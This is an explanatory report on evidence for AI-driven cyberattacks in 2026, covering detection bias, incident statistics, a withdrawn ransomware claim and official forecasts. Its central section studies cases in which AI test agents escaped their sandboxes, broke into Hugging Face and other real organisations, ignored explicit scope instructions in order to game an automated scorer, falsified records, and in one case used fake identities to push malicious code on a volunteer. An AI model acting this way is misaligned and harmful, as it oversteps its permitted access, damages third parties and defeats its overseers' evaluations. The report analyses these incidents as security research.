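The dates in May and November are those of Google's reports, not of the attacks.

No public case yet combines a named victim, a measured loss and a detailed record of what AI did. The cases with the clearest victims and harm come with the least information about AI's share of the work. The number of people affected by the South Korean thefts is known, and the Commission has described its own disruption, but nobody has published how much of either attack a person carried out. Anthropic and Google, which made the two most dramatic claims about autonomy, have said more about what AI did but have not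 named the victims.

### Which attacks come to light

AI agents are easier to notice when they are clumsy, so detected attacks are not a fair sample. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and 20 succeed. If investigators detect half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they see 40 failures and two successes, which suggests a success rate of about 5% when the true rate is 20%. This bias is probably strongest for espionage, because spies try to stay hidden, whereas ransomware gangs have to tell their victims about the attack.

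Many of the best findings also depend on careless attackers. Google found exploit_agent and the store of 23,800 secrets because their operators had left servers exposed, and Censys could count only the Artex panels that were visible from the internet. More careful groups may behave differently and may also be the most skilled.

Private use of open-weight models is especially hard to detect, because investigators must rely on traces in the victim's network, which may look like those of an ordinary script. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, but assumed that attackers were using other frontier models in similar ways. Chris Krebs, a former head of America's cyber-security agency, likewise said on LinkedIn that other models were "likely being similarly abused". The assumption was reasonable, and the later Artex cases support it, but Anthropic's investigation did not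 establish it.

Investigators then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI*, from September 2026, covers 37 groups the company tracks, yet public debate still centres on the one that got its own report. Dramatic cases attract attention and can help companies promote their products. Google used its announcement that autonomous attacks had arrived to promote its AI defences, and Anthropic argued in its espionage report that Claude was crucial for defence. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* grouped seven incidents, including a campaign in Taiwan in which attackers stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The company then told readers that its product could find the weaknesses such attackers use.

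Governments have no product to sell, but victims of any kind can have a motive to emphasise AI's role. An organisation may find it less embarrassing to say that an advanced tool defeated it than to admit that it left an old flaw unrepaired. The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but it also thinks that basic security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. If so, AI may explain how quickly attackers found weaknesses that victims could have fixed.

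The Artex cases are more convincing together than individually. Amazon, Microsoft and the FBI all link Artex to real attacks, and they have different sources and interests. They are not entirely independent, since the FBI relies partly on other people's research, but it is very unlikely that they are all wrong about attackers using the tool. By contrast, the claim that AI has run a whole attack without human help still comes mainly from Google.

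One well-supported case is enough to show that attackers use agents in this way, and there are now several. More cases would not establish what share of all attacks involves AI, because nobody knows how many AI attacks went unnoticed or how many ordinary attacks took place over the same period. To estimate that share, investigators would have to check a random sample of break-ins for signs of AI, including those in which nobody suspected it. Even this would miss attacks that left no trace of the model.

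## Break-ins by AI systems that nobody ordered

When criminals attack, investigators usually have to infer how much of the work AI did. They know much more about a few break-ins that nobody ordered, because the organisations testing the models had records of what the models did. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

### The Hugging Face break-in

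The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a given flaw in a program into a working exploit. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by METR and Redwood Research staff (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

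The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call see no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down |
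| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified AI system |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible a week after the attack ended. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

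The agents ran commands on 41 production workers, which process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ, partly because they measure different things. In a timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says it recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and counted roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Axios relayed a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks. Bloomberg may have been referring to the central phase, since OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

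Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. The actions averaged fewer than three a minute, so the agents' persistence probably mattered at least as much as their speed. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that its earlier system was slower.

Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

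### What remains disputed

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the strings they were supposed to capture, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the break-in.

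Wijk and colleagues' investigation was independent but narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact information that was not public. They did not assess the damage to Hugging Face or OpenAI's response. Because the records were so long, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though the falsifications they found were small and obvious. These problems cast more doubt on the details of the agents' behaviour than on the break-in itself, which Hugging Face had documented independently before it knew who was responsible.

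### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and further cases soon became public.

| Models from | Tester | What happened | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Broke into three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Broke into one real website | 4 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Targeted real people and an open-source project, without success | August |
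| Meta | Irregular | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | Got into three companies' websites | September |

Most of these break-ins needed little skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its cases to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model in its case exploited a basic flaw and used credentials it had found. Google's Gemini guessed credentials, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays The Verge's reporting.

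The cases involve four developers' models but are not four independent pieces of evidence, because Irregular, the company that later assessed Astra, ran all the tests in the table except AISI's. Anthropic and OpenAI say that Irregular's system was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not, and CTV News reported a similar explanation from Meta. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* says instead that the connection was there to measure the model's abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. These may be the same website, in which case a single naming error accounts for two of the break-ins.

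AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour.

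Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in twelve. The rates are not comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access and counted failed attempts. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

Models also responded differently when a target looked real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising a real company's systems. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model and Gemini both stopped. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better but admits that three cases cannot establish this.

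Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini had "acted appropriately", although it got into real websites before it stopped. Google considered the episode a case of mistaken identity and did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal asked, four months later. Other developers may have similar cases that they have not looked for or do not think worth reporting.

### How this evidence differs from tests and crimes

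Hugging Face was a working company with its own monitoring, and nobody had prepared it for a test. The break-in is therefore better evidence that models can attack live systems than success on a simulated network such as Zero Energy would be. No criminal chose the target or helped the agents, so the models' contribution is also clearer than in most reported attacks.

But the agents had been told to hack something and were running without the usual safeguards, and some could use far more computation than OpenAI's customers can buy. About 1,200 agents pooled their work by exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

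OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, perhaps too few to find one another. But the experiment measured how often models strayed from a task, not whether they would refuse a criminal who asked for an attack.

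### Warning, accident or misplaced goal

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University considered it the most autonomous hacking by a language model seen so far, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future told Axios that such abilities could soon reach ransomware groups, spies and even a "lone operator renting compute by the hour".

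The published facts support this reading about ability, because the agents chose Hugging Face themselves and found previously unknown flaws in its systems. Leslie's lone operator is more doubtful, since few people could afford tens of thousands of agents. It is unclear how many the attack needed, because OpenAI attributes the main series of intrusions to an instance of its research model, but agents shared credentials and discoveries throughout. A criminal's agents might also need less computing, because they would not spend days trying to fool a scorer.

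Others see a failure of containment and supervision. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the system had followed its instructions. Anthropic also considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. OpenAI's record supports much of this criticism. Its staff saw warning signs in May and June, and it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Its monitors for models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved them knowing what had happened.

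But Cools was wrong about the instructions. He spoke in July, before the detailed reports came out. Those reports show that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and that agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in anyway, and a few refused. Poor supervision explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they were able to break into another company.

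Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, blamed the goal itself. "The model wasn't malicious; it was just doing what it was optimized to do," he told Scientific American in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. He compared AI to a genie whose owner must word each wish exactly. The test results support part of his explanation. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

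The genie comparison fits Irregular's tests better than OpenAI's. Claude had been told to find a flag and told that it had no internet access, so treating a real website as part of the exercise was a fairly literal reading of its instructions. In OpenAI's tests, the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke an explicit instruction in order to get a passing score. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents.

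These explanations are compatible. The models were able to break in, weak supervision gave them the opportunity, and impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for another way to pass. Better supervision or solvable tasks might have prevented this break-in, but neither would stop a criminal, who would supply the goal and run the agents on their own system. Of these three factors, the models' ability therefore matters most for judging the criminal threat.

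### Attacks without an attacker

Lehane's warning about attacks from AIs was mainly about people who use open-weight models. The summer's cases show that AI systems can also carry out attacks that nobody ordered, and that attacks may come from developers and their testing partners. Lehane's advice to use superior models for defence does not address attacks from this source.

"Persistent" describes these cases better than "ongoing". OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of losing it and kept attacking Hugging Face despite thousands of failures. But these attacks took place during particular tests, and no one has reported that they continued after the testers shut the agents down.

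The cases are little help in judging how often criminals will use such models, or whether criminals can get past the safeguards on public versions. Delangue of Hugging Face saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Like the volunteers in the hacking trials, the agents did not have to turn their access into money or avoid arrest. They also tried to deceive the automated scorer far more than they tried to deceive human investigators.

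Even so, these break-ins could go unnoticed. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations its models had broken into. It reached two, and neither had detected the attack.

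## Counts of attacks, speed of exploitation and losses

National totals omit break-ins that nobody notices, such as at least two of those by Anthropic's models. The totals still matter, because individual cases and laboratory tests can't show whether attacks overall have become more frequent or more costly.

Britain's count of its most serious cyber incidents fell sharply in the year to August 2026, but reports to its privacy regulator and the number of extortion victims worldwide reached record highs later in 2026. None of these counts separates AI-enabled attacks from other attacks.

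### British incidents up to August 2026

Each autumn the NCSC publishes how many reports it received, how many incidents it had to support the victim in, and how many it rated nationally significant. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, that rating means sustained disruption to essential services or an effect on national security. The 2026 figures come from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, and the 2025 figures from Infosecurity Magazine.

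| Year to 31 August | Reports | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, but incidents needing support fell by 21%, and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, to below the 2023–24 total of 89. Models became far better at hacking over the same period, so the number of serious incidents should have risen if serious harm simply followed what models can do.

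Part of the fall in nationally significant incidents may come from the way staff rate them. The NCSC rated 48% of its incidents as nationally significant in 2025 and 24% in 2026. At the earlier share, the 337 incidents in 2026 would have included about 160 significant ones, so the drop in total incidents explains only about a third of the fall. The rest could mean that incidents were milder or that staff judged them differently. The 2026 reporting year ended on 31 August, so it includes none of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September.

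Confusion over dates can by itself make attacks appear to increase. In June Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that it had managed about 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gave the period as January to May, or 40 a month. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) gave it as the 12 months to May, or about 17 a month. The longer period is more plausible, since the NCSC supported only 337 victims of all kinds in the year to August. Computer Weekly's headline also attributed all 200 incidents to hostile states, although Horne linked only three-quarters to them.

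### Records since the summer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's data protection law, counts cyber incidents that organisations discover and report to it. It received 1,371 such reports from July to September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter, according to *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). The figure is provisional, but such figures rarely change much.

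The ICO's record number of incidents, which became public only in November, covers largely the same months as Martin's September report that attacks had not kept pace with fixes. Both can be right, because incidents may have reached a record while still rising much less than fixes did. But attacks can also seem steady only because the figures are not yet available.

The ICO's record gives little detail on the types of attack, because the regulator put most of the incidents in a catch-all category. Reports of ransomware fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, and there were 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Reports involving charities nearly doubled between the second and third quarters, from 79 to 145, while those from education and childcare fell from 135 to 115. A jump in one sector sometimes has a single cause, such as a break-in at a shared supplier, because each organisation that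 uses it may have to file its own report.

Criminals' announcements suggest that extortion is rising. Many ransomware gangs run leak sites, where they name victims to press them to pay. The security firm Sophos told Martin that gangs had named more than 1,200 new victims worldwide in October, the most it had recorded in a month and nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier. They had named about 350 British organisations so far in 2026, up roughly 50%, compared with a rise of about 25% worldwide.

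Rafe Pilling of Sophos called leak sites an "imperfect metric". Gangs can exaggerate, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear. Different definitions may also explain why ransomware figures from leak sites and the ICO differ. A gang that steals data and threatens to publish it, without scrambling any files, will name its victim on a leak site, but it is unclear whether the ICO would count the case as ransomware.

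New Zealand's cyber agency also had its busiest quarter in two years from July to September, with a sharp rise in reported incidents and larger losses, according to NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026). But most incidents reported to the agency are minor. In the same quarter of 2025, it put 1,101 of 1,200 in its lowest category, according to NCSC NZ's *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*. The total can therefore reach a high without any change in serious attacks.

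| Count | Latest period | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally significant incidents, NCSC | Year to August 2026 | 80, down 61% | Depends on staff ratings |
| Cyber incidents reported to the ICO | July–September 2026 | 1,371, a record | Type of attack mostly unknown |
| Ransomware reported to the ICO | July–September 2026 | 102, down from 111 the quarter before | May leave out pure data theft |
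| Victims named on leak sites, Sophos | October 2026 | Over 1,200, a record | Relies on criminals' claims |
| Incidents reported in New Zealand | July–September 2026 | Highest in two years | Mostly minor incidents |

### What is behind the "marked rise"

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the 24 November post that announced the "marked rise", has an incident handler and a data scientist among its authors, so the agency presumably has some figures. But Martin's account of the post gives no number of attacks, no percentage and no earlier level for comparison. Without these, the rise in AI-assisted attacks could be from two a month to ten, or from 200 to 300.

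The published evidence is a description of the incidents. Organisations in several sectors reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", the NCSC's term for tools like Artex. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

The number of recorded attacks using these tools was almost bound to rise. Artex, the one the NCSC sees most, came out only in the summer, so its count started from zero, and some attackers may just have switched to it from older tools. The count can also rise as investigators learn what a tool's activity looks like, because they can then identify attacks they would previously have put down to ordinary scanning.

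The NCSC's description is still a reason to expect more victims. According to the NCSC, these tools give a typical attacker no new abilities, but they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. An attacker with such a tool can try many more targets in the same time. The description includes no figures to show whether this has happened on a large scale.

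Security companies have provided some indirect evidence. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organisations after a break-in, reached capacity on 29 October. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia was dealing with calls from an Asian client, an American ransomware victim, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses. People in the industry call the month "Black October".

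Not all security firms agree that they are struggling to keep up (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Staff at some British firms told Martin that they were refusing clients, while other firms were busy but not overwhelmed.

A modest rise in attacks could also fill a firm's order book. A firm that normally works at 90% of its capacity has to turn clients away once demand grows by more than about 11%. Some of October's work may not have come from successful attacks. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists vulnerabilities and false alarms among the burdens on defenders, and the emergency over the PHP flaws also happened that month.

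### Time to exploit

The time to exploit is the interval between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first known use in an attack. The best-known estimates come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, which measures from the release of a fix instead. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) put the average at 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023.

This fall happened before AI models could write exploits well. Even in May 2026, most public models failed to complete a single exploit in Lee and Brumley's tests. A further fall could therefore continue an old trend. The average also cannot fall much further unless attackers strike before disclosure, which makes the interval negative. For the PHP flaws, the interval was minus four days if the attempt that Amazon detected was the first.

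The average time from disclosure to first exploitation can make attackers look faster or slower than they are. If attackers first use five flaws 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 days after disclosure, the average is 20 days. An analyst who calculates it on day 30 can't yet count the last flaw and gets five days, so the newest figures tend to look too fast. If AI then lets attackers exploit five more flaws that they would otherwise have ignored, each after 40 days, the full average rises to 30 days. Attackers seem to have slowed down, although they are exploiting twice as many flaws.

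A count of exploited flaws avoids this problem. The American agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, adding a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack and organisations can apply a remedy. But each flaw gets one entry whether attackers have used it against one victim or ten thousand. The catalogue would therefore barely reflect the change that the NCSC describes, in which agents find more victims for known weaknesses.

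The speed of exploitation also has to be compared with the number of flaws that become public. According to Martin, Horne pointed out in early November that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. If the number of fixes rises while exploitation stays the same, attackers are using a smaller share of the known flaws, which is reassuring only if organisations install the fixes.

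### Losses

Loss figures become available later than attack counts and depend heavily on a few very large cases. According to Constantin, the NCSC cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. This figure is for a typical year, so it cannot show whether losses changed in 2026.

Annual losses could rise or fall by hundreds of millions of pounds depending on whether attackers get into one or two large companies. After an attack in 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million, and the NCSC said the attack was one reason Britain's economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. Slaughter and May cites an estimate that an attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer, also in 2025, cost more than £300 million. Both attacks took place well before the agents that the NCSC reported in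 autumn 2026 were in use.

In New Zealand, direct losses rose by 76% in the first quarter of 2026, to NZ$5.6 million, according to NCSC NZ's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). Incidents rose only very slightly, to 1,164. Individuals lost NZ$5.2 million of the total, so the increase is hardly evidence of more break-ins at companies. AI may have helped deceive some of those people, but the figures do not record how many.

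Ransom payments have sometimes fallen while public alarm grew. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that they fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The total depends on how many victims agree to pay as well as how many attacks succeed, so better backups can reduce it even while attacks increase. Insurance claims are more reliable in one respect, because insurers have a reason to check the loss. But they cover only insured organisations, and a claim for lost business can take months to settle.

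The delay also affects the industry's two most cited annual reports, from the telecoms company Verizon and from Mandiant. The 2026 editions came out in the first half of the year and draw mainly on cases from 2025, so they can provide a baseline for the autumn but cannot measure what happened then.

### The withdrawn claim about ransomware

One widely repeated estimate is that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". It came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Safe Security. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

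Siegel and colleagues started with 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". They listed eight such groups, led by LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548. The eight groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the researchers had counted every attack by any group they believed used AI, whether or not AI played a part in it. If the groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the share of recorded attacks involving AI would have been about 8%.

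The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the period studied. The clearest support concerned FunkSec, which the security firm Check Point had described as allegedly powered by AI, but FunkSec made only 74 of the attacks, less than 3%. The paper also presented WannaCry and NotPetya, two ordinary worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

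Kevin Beaumont, who soon also questioned Anthropic's espionage report, publicly criticized the paper in autumn 2025. He tracks many of the groups and said there was no evidence that they used AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the spread of WannaCry, ridiculed the paper too. In early November 2025, The Register reported that MIT's business school had taken the paper off its website and posted a notice that it was being updated in response to recent reviews.

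Ransomware groups may still have used AI in those years, but the withdrawal leaves the share of attacks that involved it unknown. Investigators could easily repeat the mistake with the attacks of 2026 by counting all of a group's attacks as AI-enabled once they link the group to Artex.

### Why a detector can mislead

Judging each attack separately would avoid that mistake but introduce another. Suppose AI runs 50 of 1,000 intrusions, and investigators use a detector that catches 80% of those 50 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

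| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not AI-run | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 of the 1,000 intrusions, but AI ran only 40 of those flagged, or about 30%. Someone who trusted the flags would conclude that AI runs 13.5% of intrusions, when the true share is 5%. False flags outnumber correct ones because ordinary intrusions are 19 times as common as AI-run ones.

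Investigators who know the detector's error rates can correct for them. If q is the share of intrusions that the detector flags, c the share of AI-run intrusions it catches and w the share of the others it wrongly flags, then the true share is

p = (q − w)/(c − w)

In the example, p = (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to w, the rate at which the detector wrongly flags ordinary intrusions. If the investigators believed that w was 12% instead of 10%, they would calculate a share of about 2%. Nobody knows these rates for real attacks, because measuring them requires a set of intrusions in which the role of AI is already certain.

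The same errors distort changes over time. If AI-run intrusions doubled to 100 out of 1,000, investigators would flag 170, an increase of only 26%. If the number stayed at 50 but news about AI made investigators more suspicious, they might wrongly flag 15% of ordinary intrusions. They would then flag about 183 in total, more than if AI-run intrusions had doubled.

### Other obstacles

Reporting habits can have a similar effect on the overall totals. If victims report 10% of attacks in one year and 12% in the next, the number of reports grows by 20% even if the number of attacks stays the same. Publicity about AI may encourage victims to look harder for attacks and report more of them. Other victims do not report attacks because they fear embarrassment or do not know that a break-in occurred.

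Attacks also increase for reasons unrelated to AI. Pilling attributed October's surge on leak sites mainly to the gangs Qilin, The Gentlemen and n0n, and to several smaller, apparently new groups. Criminals regularly leave one gang and start another, and did so before they had AI. Pilling did include AI among the causes of the broader threat, because established gangs had adopted it and more attacks involved agents. But a gang's name on a leak site does not show how much AI contributed to a break-in.

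Old weaknesses could also explain a rise in attacks. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest review began with attacks on internet-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote access services. People and AI agents can both use all four methods, so a rise in any of them could come from more AI, more criminals or more neglected systems.

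### Telling a new phase from an existing trend

Attacks were already increasing before AI agents could do much, so a rise from 2025 to 2026 would not by itself indicate a new phase. It is more useful to compare the 2026 count with the number the earlier trend would have produced.

| Measure | If the old trend continues | If AI has started a new phase |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Grow at about the earlier rate | Stay well above that rate for several quarters |
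| Ways in | Keep roughly their present shares | Known flaws in internet-facing systems grow fastest |
| Targets per attacker | Change slowly | Small groups attack many more organisations at once |
| Independent counts | Some rise while others fall | Regulators, insurers and security firms all record a rise |
| AI's share in a random sample of break-ins | Rises only as AI replaces older tools | Rises along with the total number of break-ins |

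The last row matters most for separating AI from other causes, but no public series yet provides both AI's share and the total. If AI's share grows while the total stays on its old path, attackers have mostly changed tools. If the total grows but AI's share does not, something other than AI is responsible for the growth.

The leak-site figures allow a rough version of the first comparison. Sophos's October total implies about 730 victims in October 2025. Growth of 25%, roughly the worldwide rate for 2026, would have produced about 910 in October 2026, but gangs named more than 1,200, nearly a third more. Random variation could not plausibly explain a gap that large if the attacks were independent, but they are not, because one gang can publish a large batch of victims at once. A single month is therefore weak evidence.

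Britain's figures are weaker evidence of a new phase. Pilling described the worldwide increase as "a recent surge", but the British one as "a steady climb all year", so it began before the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. The ICO's record quarter includes only one month of that period. Its figures for October to December will cover the first full quarter, and the NCSC's next annual count will run to August 2027.

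## Official forecasts and the argument over attack and defence

Hospitals, banks and ministries have to set their security budgets before the NCSC publishes its next annual count in autumn 2027, so they rely on forecasts. Government forecasts differ from the companies' warnings in their methods and in how they express uncertainty.

### How an intelligence assessment works

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British spy agency that specialises in communications. The NCSC said in its May 2025 assessment that its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. An AI developer mostly sees what people do with its own models, whereas GCHQ may know what a foreign hacking group is planning.

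The analysts also use fixed terms for probability. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government office that sets standards for this work, publishes a yardstick that gives each term an approximate range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
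| Almost certain | 95% or more |

An event rated "unlikely" on this scale happens about three times in ten, although many people take the word to mean that it won't happen.

When terms such as "unlikely" have fixed probabilities, outsiders can check an agency's record over many forecasts. About 30% of the events that analysts call unlikely should happen. If half of them do, the analysts are underestimating those risks. OpenAI's warnings can't be checked this way because they use "could", which has no agreed probability.

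Official assessments also have weaknesses. Outsiders cannot examine the secret sources, and the NCSC, too, has something to gain from alarm. Martin reported that the NCSC's November annual review set out £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across British infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. Such spending is easier to justify when the threat is growing, but this is a weaker motive than a company has when its revenue depends on selling protection.

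### How the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 turned out

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, rated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack over the next two years. Unskilled attackers would gain most in phishing, though from a low base. They would gain nothing in moving through a network, where even the most capable states would gain only minimally.

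The phishing rating has held up well. In the trial that Heiding and colleagues published later that year, AI-written emails got as many clicks as those written by experts. But the rating for movement through networks was probably too low for capable states. In September 2025, within the two-year period, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had Claude search victims' networks and test stolen passwords. Claude also sorted the stolen data by value, a use the NCSC had predicted.

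The NCSC also judged it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. It wrote that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had managed to harness AI. Incident totals are not a safe basis for this test, because they do not separate AI's effect from other causes. Judged by totals alone, the jump in nationally significant incidents in 2024–25 would support the forecast, and the steep fall a year later would suggest that attackers had stopped benefiting from AI.

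Several judgements from May 2025 fit later events better. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities in systems without the latest fixes, which is what Artex and exploit_agent do. It thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools, and then sell access to the results. Artex began as a tool for penetration testers, and illegal resellers now offer access to commercial models. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

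The NCSC's most important judgement for the question of a new phase was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027". It added that skilled people would have to stay involved. Three cases from 2026 come close to contradicting this.

| Case | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Agents chose the target, found unknown flaws and broke in without human direction | No criminal or state ordered it |
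| exploit_agent, reported in November | Google believes it attacked real organisations without human involvement | It uses known vulnerabilities, so it may not be "advanced" |
| Zero Energy, reported in December | Models took over a hardened network without guidance | It was a test, and the models started inside the network |

The Hugging Face break-in came 14 months after the assessment and could count as the event judged unlikely. If an attacker must have ordered it, though, the event has arguably still not happened. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027.

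Either way, the forecast was not badly wrong. Suppose a rival forecaster had put the chance at 60% and the NCSC at 30%. The result would favour the rival by two to one if the event happened, and the NCSC by 1.75 to one if it did not. One outcome is therefore weak evidence about who forecasts better. A company that heard "unlikely" and made no preparations made a worse mistake than the NCSC, because a 30% chance of such an attack is high.

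### Judgements to 2028

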